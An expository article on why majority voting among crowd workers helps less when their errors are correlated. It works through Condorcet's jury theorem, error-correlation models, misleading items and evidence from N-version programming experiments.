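# Correlated worker errors and the limits of voting in crowdsourcing

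## Majority voting in crowdsourcing and the assumption of independent errors

Crowdsourcing is the practice of splitting a large job into small tasks and offering them to many people over the internet. Much of this work is labelling, such as deciding whether a comment is abusive or which meaning a word has in a sentence. Any one worker may be careless or misread the question, so buyers often pay several people to answer the same question and keep the majority answer. This can produce good labels from mediocre individual answers if workers' errors are independent. When workers make the same mistakes, extra votes help much less and sometimes make the result worse.

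### From microtask to label

Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the largest marketplaces for such work, opened in late 2005 and closed in September 2026. At one time it had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes it from the perspective of someone who relied on it for full-time work. Employers, known as requesters, posted small units of work called microtasks, such as surveys, content moderation and AI training, which typically paid little.

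Low pay makes it affordable to collect several answers to the same question. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) was an early test of whether low-paid crowd workers could replace expert annotators. In one of its five tasks, each item (one question, image or text that needs a label) was a pair of sentences, and the worker had to say whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a sentence about a government's plan to raise oil prices.

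On Mechanical Turk, the requester chose the payment and the redundancy, the number of workers who label the same item. Snow and colleagues had ten workers label each of 800 sentence pairs. They received the 8,000 answers in a little over 89 hours and paid $8 in all, or one cent per pair. They took the majority vote for each pair and broke five-to-five ties at random.

Measuring the quality of the crowd's labels requires gold labels, which are answers treated as correct that come from a source other than the crowd's vote, usually experts or records. The majority vote of ten workers matched the experts' gold labels on 89.7% of pairs. This was close to the rate at which experts had agreed with one another when labelling parts of the same collection, which was 91% and 96%.

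Gold labels can be wrong. In another of the tasks, workers chose among three senses of the word "president" in 177 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the gold label only once, by nine votes to one. The majority was right, because the sentence was about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya and the gold label was the sense for the head of a company.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, analysed groups that decide between two options by majority. Suppose that exactly one option is correct, that each of *n* voters picks it with the same probability *p*, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Let *n* be odd, so that ties cannot occur. The probability that the majority is right is then

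$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those *k* voters, the remaining factors give the probability that exactly those voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* greater than *n*/2. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as *n* increases through the odd numbers, and approaches 1.

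Take workers who are right 70% of the time. Three of them are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same sum for larger crowds, and for less accurate workers, gives these figures:

| Votes per item | Majority right if each worker is right 70% of the time | If 50% | If 30% |
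|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 50.0% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 50.0% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 50.0% | 2.6% |

The majority's accuracy climbs towards certainty because of the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin that is biased towards the truth. If each toss has a 70% chance of being correct, the share of correct tosses settles near 70% as the tosses accumulate, and becomes very unlikely to be below half.

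Each added pair of votes corrects more errors than it introduces whenever *p* is above one half. Suppose three workers have answered and the requester buys two more answers. The new votes can change the outcome only if the first three split two to one and both new votes match the minority answer. The first three split two to one for the wrong answer on 18.9% of items, and both new votes are right on 49% of these, which corrects 9.3% of all items. The first three split two to one for the right answer on 44.1% of items, and both new votes are wrong on 9% of these, which introduces errors on 4.0% of all items. The net gain is 5.3 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%.

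When worker accuracy is below one half, more votes push the majority's accuracy towards zero. The formula treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, so the last column of the table mirrors the second. If workers were this bad across a whole job, the requester could discover it with a few gold labels and reverse their answers. It is harder to correct a crowd that has good overall accuracy but falls below one half on some items, because the requester does not know which answers to reverse.

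Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists five assumptions behind the classical theorem: voters are equally accurate, they do better than chance, they are independent, each picks exactly one option, and there are exactly two options. Dropping some of these weakens the result only moderately. With several options, the probability that the most frequent answer is right still approaches 1 as the crowd grows, provided each worker is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. On a question with three options, 40% accuracy is enough if the errors are split equally between the other two.

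Unequal accuracy is a bigger problem, because a larger crowd can then be less accurate than a smaller one. If two workers who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time. Accuracy still tends to 100% as the crowd grows if every worker's accuracy exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin.

The independence assumption causes the most trouble. Karge warns that correlated errors can erode the majority's advantage or reverse it. A good result from a vote is not evidence that the errors were independent. Ten independent workers who were each right 70% of the time would reach 90.1% accuracy by majority vote (the same as nine, since under random tie-breaking the tenth vote makes no difference on average). Snow and colleagues measured almost exactly that accuracy on the sentence pairs, but more accurate workers whose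 mistakes overlapped could have produced the same figure.

### Three meanings of independence

"The workers are independent" can mean that their votes are unrelated, that their errors are unrelated given the true answer, or that their errors are unrelated given the particular item. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish such conditions in *Independent Opinions?* by asking what causes people's opinions.

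Votes on the same item are almost never unconditionally independent, and a requester should not want them to be. Suppose half of the sentence pairs deserve a "yes" and workers are right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair. Before any answers are seen, the probability that a given worker will say "yes" is 50%. Once one worker has said "yes", the probability that a second will do so rises to 58%, because the first answer is evidence about the pair they are both judging. Competent people agree because they are tracking the same fact. Dietrich and Spiekermann construct an exception in which the question is whether two suspects will both set out for a meeting, and two agents each watch a different suspect. The agents' opinions can be unrelated because each observes only one of the two facts that settle the question. Workers who label the same item do not divide the evidence in this way.

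The usual modern statement of the theorem requires errors to be independent given the true answer. This is the ordinary meaning of conditional independence in work on crowd labels. In symbols, if *x* is the true answer and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the workers' answers,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\times\cdots\times P(y_n \mid x)$$

Snow and colleagues made the same assumption in their model for correcting individual workers' biases. It means that when the correct answer for a pair is known to be "yes", one worker's "no" gives no reason to expect the same mistake from another. The theorem also requires workers to be right more than half the time on both the "yes" items and the "no" items, considered separately. If 70% of the pairs deserve a "yes" and every worker clicks "yes" without reading, each worker is 70% accurate, and so is the majority vote, however many workers take part.

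Conditional independence in this sense is a strong assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that, if workers do not influence one another, it holds when the true answer is the only thing that affects more than one worker's opinion. In their counterexample, sunshine makes jurors lenient. One juror's mistaken "innocent" is then evidence of sunshine, which makes the same mistake by the next juror more likely, even if the jurors never speak. Crowd workers who work alone at home and cannot see each other's answers can also make correlated errors, because working apart stops one answer from causing another but does not remove the causes that workers share.

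Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, gives a more drastic case. If we knew the correct answer and learned that the first 99 of 100 voters got it wrong, we would sensibly conclude that something about the case is misleading and that the last voter probably got it wrong too. Under conditional independence, those 99 mistakes would be irrelevant to the last vote.

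A natural way to repair the assumption is to hold more things fixed. Errors are independent given the item if, once we fix the true answer, the wording, the instructions and everything else that several workers share, the only remaining causes of error are accidents particular to each worker, such as a bad night's sleep or a moment's inattention. This weaker assumption is much easier to believe, but it does not imply the theorem's conclusion, because accuracy now varies from item to item and may be below one half on some items.

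Suppose workers are right 75% of the time on nine items in ten, and only 25% of the time on the remaining, misleading items. Their overall accuracy is 70%, and their errors on any given item are independent. But someone who sees one worker err, without knowing which kind of item it is, should raise their estimate of the chance that the next worker errs on it from 30% to 37.5%. A majority of eleven votes is right 87.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% if workers were 70% accurate on every item. More votes make the majority nearly always right on the ordinary items and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy approaches a limit of 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, for mixtures of this kind, a large crowd's accuracy tends to the share of items that are not misleading. If the two accuracies are less symmetrical than 75% and 25%, a larger crowd can even do worse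 than a smaller one, although most items are ordinary.

Dietrich's title refers to this dilemma. It is reasonable to believe that people are right more often than wrong over a whole class of questions, but their errors are then correlated. Fixing one question makes it reasonable to believe that the remaining errors are independent, but then nobody can be sure that people are more often right than wrong on that question. A nine-to-one split shows that something pushed workers strongly towards one answer, but a requester cannot tell whether that answer is right without already knowing the truth or getting evidence from outside the vote. In the case of the Egyptian president, rereading the sentence was enough to tell.

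Workers share errors for several reasons. Some items are hard or misleading, so most people guess or err in the same direction. Requesters give everyone the same instructions, and workers may consult the same outside sources, so one ambiguity or mistake can affect many answers. Workers also have common misconceptions that rewording the task will not remove. Workers who can see earlier answers may follow them instead of using their own judgement. Their answers are then not independent even when the item is held fixed, because one answer influences the next.

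## How correlation between errors limits a majority vote

The error correlation *r* measures how much two workers' mistakes overlap. Each worker gets a score of 1 on every item they label correctly and 0 on every item they get wrong, and *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two workers get exactly the same items wrong.

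Suppose two workers are each right on 80% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of items. If both are instead right on two thirds of items, the covariance of their scores (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is 0.667 − 0.64 = 0.027. Dividing this by the variance of one worker's scores, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, gives an error correlation of about 0.17. Under one common model, even this modest correlation keeps the majority's error rate above 6%, however many workers vote.

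### Variance and the effective number of votes

The majority is wrong when the share of correct votes on an item falls below one half, so the first thing to work out is how widely that share varies. Suppose *n* workers label each item, each worker is right with probability *p*, and every pair of workers has the same error correlation *r*. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Each of the *n* scores has variance *p*(1−*p*), and each of the *n*(*n*−1) ordered pairs has covariance *p*(1−*p*)*r*. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

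$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,p(1-p)\,r}{n^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

If workers' errors are independent, the variance of the fraction of wrong votes is *p*(1−*p*)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. If the errors have a positive correlation *r*, the variance approaches *p*(1−*p*)*r*, because adding votes averages out errors particular to individual workers but not errors from causes that all the workers share.

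If nine workers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the share of correct votes has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so the majority threshold of 0.50 is 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the standard deviation rises to 0.31 and the threshold is only 0.65 standard deviations below the mean. At that correlation, adding more workers cannot reduce the standard deviation below about 0.29.

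The effective number of votes expresses the same loss in a more convenient unit. It is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Nine votes at *r* = 0.39 are equivalent to 9/4.12, or about 2.2, independent votes. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 here. A requester who bought 100 votes per item instead of nine would gain about a third of an independent vote.

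Putting the effective number into Condorcet's formula can give a badly wrong figure for the majority's accuracy, because the effective number describes only the variance of the vote share. The majority's accuracy also depends on how the errors are arranged.

### Accuracy that varies from item to item

Errors become correlated whenever accuracy varies from item to item, for instance because some items are harder. Suppose all workers have the same probability *q* of being right on a given item, their errors on that item are independent, and *q* varies across items around an average of *p*. Two workers are both right on a given item with probability *q*². The covariance of their scores over all items is therefore the average of *q*² minus *p*², which is the variance of *q*, and

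$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}$$

This description applies to any unlimited supply of interchangeable voters, meaning voters who can swap places without changing the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such voters behave exactly as if each item had its own common accuracy and the voters erred independently given that accuracy. Krishna Ladha built a jury theorem on this result in 1993, and *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) generalises that theorem. Crowdsourcing workers are roughly interchangeable when a requester assigns items to them at random.

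Calculating the majority's accuracy requires choosing a distribution for *q*. A standard choice is the beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to *q*^(*a*−1) (1−*q*)^(*b*−1). Its mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*), and the error correlation is 1/(*a*+*b*+1). Setting *a* = *p*(1−*r*)/*r* and *b* = (1−*p*)(1−*r*)/*r* gives a mean of *p* and an error correlation of *r*.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock recommendations from three AI models, derived the accuracy of a majority of three under this model:

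$$M(r) = \frac{p\,\bigl(p+r(1-p)\bigr)\bigl(3-2p+r(2p-1)\bigr)}{1+r}$$

The majority's accuracy equals Condorcet's value at *r* = 0 and *p* at *r* = 1, where all three workers always vote the same way. Zhang proved that it falls steadily as *r* rises from 0 to 1 if *p* is between one half and 1. If three workers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent and 85.7% when their error correlation is one sixth. If *p* is below one half, correlation raises the majority's accuracy towards *p*.

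A very large crowd is wrong on the items where *q* is below one half. The error floor, the error rate that remains however many votes the requester adds, is therefore the probability of drawing such an item. For *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 1/6, *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the density is 4*q*³, and the floor is (1/2)⁴ = 6.25%. The error rate falls towards it slowly:

| Votes per item | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, beta model with *r* = 1/6 |
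|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.9% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| 101 | Nearly 0% | 6.6% |
| No limit | 0% | 6.25% |

Correlation also makes unanimity weaker evidence. If three independent workers with 80% accuracy all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is wrong 1.5% of the time. In the beta model with an error correlation of one sixth, it is wrong 4.8% of the time.

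### A shared Gaussian factor and latent correlation

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, represent the common cause as a random quantity that shifts every voter's judgement of an item. Each voter *i* has an unobserved score

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here *W* is shared by all voters on the item, and *ε*ᵢ is specific to voter *i*. *W* and all the *ε*ᵢ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Voter *i* is right if *Z*ᵢ is at most Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so each voter is right with probability *p*. The latent correlation *ρ* is the correlation between two voters' unobserved scores.

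To find the error floor, hold *W* at some value *w*. The voters then err independently, and each is right with probability

$$q(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

This is below one half exactly when *w* exceeds Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*. An infinite crowd therefore errs with probability

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

If each worker errs on 20% of items, *p* = 0.8 and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.842. At a latent correlation of 0.3, dividing by √0.3 gives 1.54, which puts the floor on the majority vote's error rate at about 6%. At a correlation of 0.6, the quotient is 1.09 and the floor is about 14%, so even an infinite crowd removes less than a third of a single worker's errors.

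Li and Hai allow both accuracy and correlation to depend on the true answer. If workers are 80% accurate on every item, and their latent correlation is 0.3 on items whose answer is "yes" and 0.6 on items whose answer is "no", the error floor of a majority vote is 6% on the "yes" items and 14% on the "no" items. Changing the number of votes needed for a "yes" can shift errors from one group to the other but cannot eliminate them, because Li and Hai prove that every rule based only on the votes has a positive error floor if both correlations are positive.

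Latent correlation and error correlation are different numbers. A requester can calculate error correlation directly from workers' right-or-wrong records on items with gold labels. Latent correlation requires a further step, which statisticians call tetrachoric estimation: finding the *ρ* that would reproduce the two workers' accuracies and the rate at which both are right. These figures show how the two compare for workers with 80% accuracy:

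| Latent correlation *ρ* | Error correlation *r* | Ceiling on effective votes, 1/*r* | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 6.1 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 19% |

The conversion also depends on accuracy. A latent correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.19 at 50% accuracy, but only 0.10 at 95%. Someone who measures an error correlation of 0.37 and enters it into the Gaussian formula as the latent correlation *ρ* will get a floor of 8% instead of 14%. This mistake is easy to make because Li and Hai use *ρ* for latent correlation, while Zhang and Karge use it for error correlation.

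If we give the beta model the accuracy and error correlations in this table, its floors are also about 6%, 14% and 19%. Despite this close match, a requester needs to know more than *p* and *r*.

### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the majority's accuracy

The accuracy of a three-worker majority vote depends on how often each pair of workers is right together and how often all three are. As Zhang points out, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three are right. Let *s* be the probability that a given pair is right and *t* the probability that all three are. Exactly two are right with probability 3(*s* − *t*), so the majority is right with probability 3*s* − 2*t*. If each worker is 80% accurate and the pairwise error correlation is one sixth, *s* is two thirds, but *t* can be anywhere from 0.533 to 0.6, so the majority's accuracy can range from 80% to 93.3%.

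If three workers are each 80% accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of 1/6, their majority vote can be between 80% and 93.3% accurate. It is 93.3% accurate when all three err together on 6.7% of items and exactly one errs on another 40%. It is 80% accurate when two workers err on 20% of items, outvoting the third, and exactly one errs on another 20%. Independent workers would reach 89.6%. A positively correlated trio can therefore beat an independent one, because a single error doesn't change the majority and a third error doesn't change the result once two workers have made the same mistake.

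The same problem occurs with infinite crowds. When average worker accuracy is 80% and the error correlation is one sixth, the effective number of votes cannot exceed six. The error floor still depends on how *q*, the probability that a worker labels a given item correctly, varies across items. If *q* is about 96% on half the items and 64% on the other half, the error floor is zero, because *q* is always above one half. If *q* is about 89% on 78% of items and 49% on the remaining 22%, the majority is wrong on 22% of items, compared with 20% for a single worker.

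Negative correlation can make a majority vote much more accurate. Suppose items come in three equally common kinds, and each of three workers gets a different kind wrong every time and the other two kinds right. Each worker is right two thirds of the time, and the correlation between any two workers' errors is −0.5. Only one worker errs on any item, so the majority is always right. With three independent workers of the same accuracy, the majority would be right 74.1% of the time.

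Crowds are unlikely to show much negative correlation between errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as rare, since shared causes usually push voters in the same direction. Variance also cannot be negative, so the average correlation among *n* equally accurate workers cannot be lower than −1/(*n*−1), which is −0.5 for three workers and −0.1 for eleven. Even when the correlation is negative, a majority vote may not help. Three workers with 60% accuracy and an error correlation of −0.04 can have a majority that is right only 55% of the time, if all three are right on 25% of items, only two on 30% and only one on 45%.

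### Jury theorems for dependent votes

Jury theorists have tried to identify the kinds of dependence between voters under which majority voting still works. In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability *π* and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The leader doesn't vote and is as accurate as each individual voter.

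Karge derives the error correlation between two voters from the leader's influence. If each voter copies the leader with probability *π*, both copy with probability *π*², and their votes are then identical. Otherwise their votes are independent, so the error correlation is *π*². Voters who copy the leader 30% of the time have an error correlation of only 0.09.

When the leader is wrong, the only correct votes come from people who ignore the leader and judge correctly, a share of (1−*π*)*p*. A large crowd is still right if this share exceeds one half, which requires *π* < 1 − 1/(2*p*). For voters with 80% accuracy, the threshold is *π* = 0.375, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.14. As the crowd grows, its error rate approaches zero below this threshold, even though errors are correlated, but approaches 20% above it, because the crowd is then wrong whenever the leader is.

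Karge gives a version for any number of options. Let Δ*p* be a margin by which voters, judging for themselves, are on average more likely to choose the correct option than any other. The crowd's accuracy approaches 1 if *π* is below Δ*p*/(1+Δ*p*), or equivalently if the error correlation is below the square of that threshold. The guarantee can be weak for crowds of realistic size. Suppose 100 voters choose among five options with a margin of 0.3, and 10% of the time they copy a leader who is right half the time. Karge's lower bound on the crowd's accuracy is then 48%.

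The threshold does not carry over from one model of dependence to another, although Karge presents the translation as a way to transfer results between them. At 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 1/11, an infinite crowd with an opinion leader is always right. In the beta model, the same accuracy and correlation give *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and the infinite crowd is wrong on 2% of items.

A shared influence can also leave voters' errors uncorrelated. If the leader's accuracy is *p̂*, Karge's formula for the covariance between two votes is *π*²*p̂*(1−*p̂*). This is zero for a leader who is wrong on every item, because the leader's effect is the same on every item. Yet if voters with 80% accuracy copy such a leader 40% of the time, their accuracy drops to 48%, and the majority vote of a large crowd is wrong on every item. A requester would see this in the workers' accuracy on gold-labelled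 items, but not in the correlation of their errors.

Other theorists put conditions on the correlation itself. Ladha (1992) replaced independence with an upper limit on the average correlation between voters. The variance formula explains why such a limit can work. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, a vote share with mean *p* and variance *V* falls to one half or lower with probability at most

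$$\frac{V}{V+(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

For an infinite crowd, *V* is *p*(1−*p*)*r*. With 80% accuracy and an error correlation of one sixth, the error floor is therefore at most 22.9%, whatever the pattern of dependence. Setting the bound equal to one worker's error rate, 1−*p*, and solving for *r* shows that an infinite crowd errs no more often than one of its members if *r* is at most ((*p*−½)/*p*)². At 80% accuracy this limit is 0.14, the same figure as the opinion-leader threshold.

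The bound shrinks to zero if the average correlation does so as the crowd grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general result of this kind: a suitable voting rule converges to the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as their number increases. For example, if 1,000 workers are split into independent teams of ten, and the members of each team copy one another exactly, their votes are worth 100 independent votes. Recruiting more teams then makes the majority as accurate as the requester likes. But if one set of confusing instructions misleads all the workers, recruiting more of them does not have this effect, because the average correlation does not fall.

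According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorems in Berg (1993), *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, show that larger groups can still do better when votes are dependent, and that more independence leads to better majority decisions. Serguei Kaniovski (2010) found a more mixed picture, which Karge summarises as the jury's accuracy improving or deteriorating depending on the voters' competence and the structure of the correlation. Suppose workers are 55% accurate, every pair has an error correlation of 0.4, and all correlations among three or more workers are zero. A majority vote is then right 54.5% of the time with three workers and only 52.0% of the time with five, so a single worker would be a better choice than either group.

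Dietrich and Spiekermann object to theorems that keep Condorcet's conclusion that a large majority is almost certain to be right. By the classical theorem, if 100,000 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann find this unbelievable for real electorates and blame the independence premise. In their main example, economists who cannot communicate must say in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent. If they all rely on the same evidence, and it makes the banks look healthier than they are, most of them will be wrong.

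Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore restate the theorem with two new premises. Errors need only be independent given the item, and the accuracy *q* on a randomly chosen item must "tend to exceed" one half, meaning that, for any amount *e*, an accuracy of ½ + *e* is at least as likely as an accuracy of ½ − *e*. Under these premises, the majority's accuracy never falls as the crowd grows, and it approaches the probability that *q* is above one half plus half the probability that *q* is exactly one half. The beta model meets the second premise whenever *a* is at least *b*, so adding votes never makes its majority less accurate, but that accuracy approaches a limit below 1.

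High average accuracy is not enough to satisfy the second premise. In a counterexample by Dietrich and Spiekermann, voters are right 99% of the time on half the items and 49% of the time on the other half. One voter is right 74% of the time, but a large enough crowd is right only 50% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls very slowly, from 74.2% with three voters to about 71% with 101 and about 63% with 1,001. A requester buying five or ten labels per item would not notice the decline.

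The shared cause may also be the evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, votes depend on one body of evidence, and on the truth only through that evidence. Even an ideal reading of the evidence can then give the wrong verdict, however many jurors vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, so that each new vote adds evidence. Most labelling is closer to the courtroom. A thousand workers looking at the same blurred photograph may settle what it appears to show, but they cannot recover detail the camera did not capture.

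## Hard and misleading items as a cause of shared errors

Workers who never communicate will still make many of the same mistakes if some items are harder than others. For equally able workers, the covariance of their scores is the variance of *q*, the probability of being right on a given item. The same reasoning covers workers whose abilities differ. If two workers are right on an item with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and err independently on it, the covariance of their scores *X*₁ and *X*₂ is

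$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2) = E[q_1q_2]-E[q_1]\,E[q_2] = \mathrm{Cov}(q_1,q_2)$$

The errors are therefore correlated to the extent that both workers find the same items hard. The covariance of their errors can be negative if one worker is more accurate on items whose answer is "yes" and the other on items whose answer is "no".

### A crowd that gets worse after five votes

Suppose that on 80% of items each worker is right 90% of the time. The other 20% are misleading items, on which each worker is right only 30% of the time. Mean accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Accuracy is 0.12 above the mean on ordinary items and 0.48 below it on misleading ones, so its variance across items is 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.0576. Dividing by 0.78 × 0.22 gives an error correlation of 0.34. If one worker gets an item wrong, the chance that another does too rises from 22% to 48%.

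| Votes per item | Majority right on ordinary items | On misleading items | On all items | Independence formula at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% | 92.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |
| 11 | Nearly 100% | 7.8% | 81.5% | 98.1% |
| 21 | Nearly 100% | 2.6% | 80.5% | 99.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

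Accuracy peaks at five votes because, beyond that, too few errors remain on ordinary items for correcting them to offset the added errors on misleading ones. As a share of the whole job, going from three votes to five gains 1.6 percentage points on ordinary items and loses 1.1 on misleading ones. Going from five to seven gains only 0.5 and loses 0.7. A requester who measured 78% worker accuracy on gold labels and trusted the independence formula would buy eleven votes per item and expect errors on about 2% of items, but the actual error rate would be more than 18%.

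Unanimity is also weaker evidence here. When five workers agree, they are wrong 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for independent workers of the same accuracy.

Items that are merely hard do much less damage than misleading ones, because voting can still label them reliably, though the extra votes cost money. If workers were right 55% of the time on the difficult fifth of the job, instead of 30%, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.14, but extra votes would help on every item. The majority would be right on about 93% of items with eleven votes and about 97% with 101, and its accuracy would approach 100% as more votes were added.

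With very many votes, the two kinds of item in the original example would show different levels of agreement. Out of 100 workers, about 90 would agree on an ordinary item, and about 70 would agree on the wrong answer to a misleading one. A requester who knew the mix of items in the job could therefore reverse every 70–30 result. But in a real job, a 70–30 split can also come from a hard item on which the majority is right.

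### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and follows the majority. Each program corresponds to a worker and each input to an item. The method was expensive, and interest in it was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Now that language models can write programs cheaply, people have started to experiment with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

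In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had been through several million tests.

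The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates predict that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

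If we treat the programs as interchangeable, these counts imply an error correlation of only about 0.02. Even this small correlation matters because failures are so rare that a few shared ones greatly outnumber the coincidences expected by chance. Suppose we pick three programs at random and count their vote as failing when at least two of them fail. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that the vote would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. Voting would remove 95% of failures, but if the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on only about one input in a million.

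Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and limited precision made the results wrong in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment and found no ambiguity behind the common faults. The teaching at one university was not the cause either, because the common faults they analysed involved programs from both universities.

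The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. This suggests that varying difficulty was at least part of the cause of the shared errors, but the experiment does not establish it. Knight and Leveson also suggest that people share typical misconceptions, and that testing may catch unusual faults while leaving common ones in place. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

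Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how difficulty could produce such coincidences. They imagine a population of programmers and let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion whose programs would fail on input *x*. The covariance formula for equally able workers then applies to failures instead of correct answers. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is higher than it would be if they failed independently, and the difference is the variance of *θ*. They prove that independence requires *θ* to be the same on practically every input, which they consider unlikely in most applications.

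They stress that rare failures need not be independent. In one of their invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. A single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Under the independence formula, a majority vote needs five programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but it actually needs seventeen. Adding programs always helps in this example because no input makes more than half of them fail.

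Other examples by Eckhardt and Lee include a few inputs that most programs get wrong. In one, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises as more are added, though it stays below that of a single program. They also prove that voting is at least as good as using one program under essentially the same condition as Dietrich and Spiekermann's later jury theorem, which requires accuracy to "tend to exceed" one half. The crowd whose accuracy peaks at five votes does not meet this condition, because 20% of its items have an accuracy of 30% and none has an accuracy of 70%.

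### Which models can represent a misleading item

Statistical models of crowd labelling estimate how reliable each worker is and, in some cases, how difficult each item is, to improve on the majority vote. They differ in whether they allow a worker who is usually right to be more likely wrong than right on a particular item.

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the true answers. The model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the worker is to give each answer for each possible true answer. For example, a worker might say "yes" to 90% of items whose true answer is "yes" and to 70% of items whose true answer is "no".

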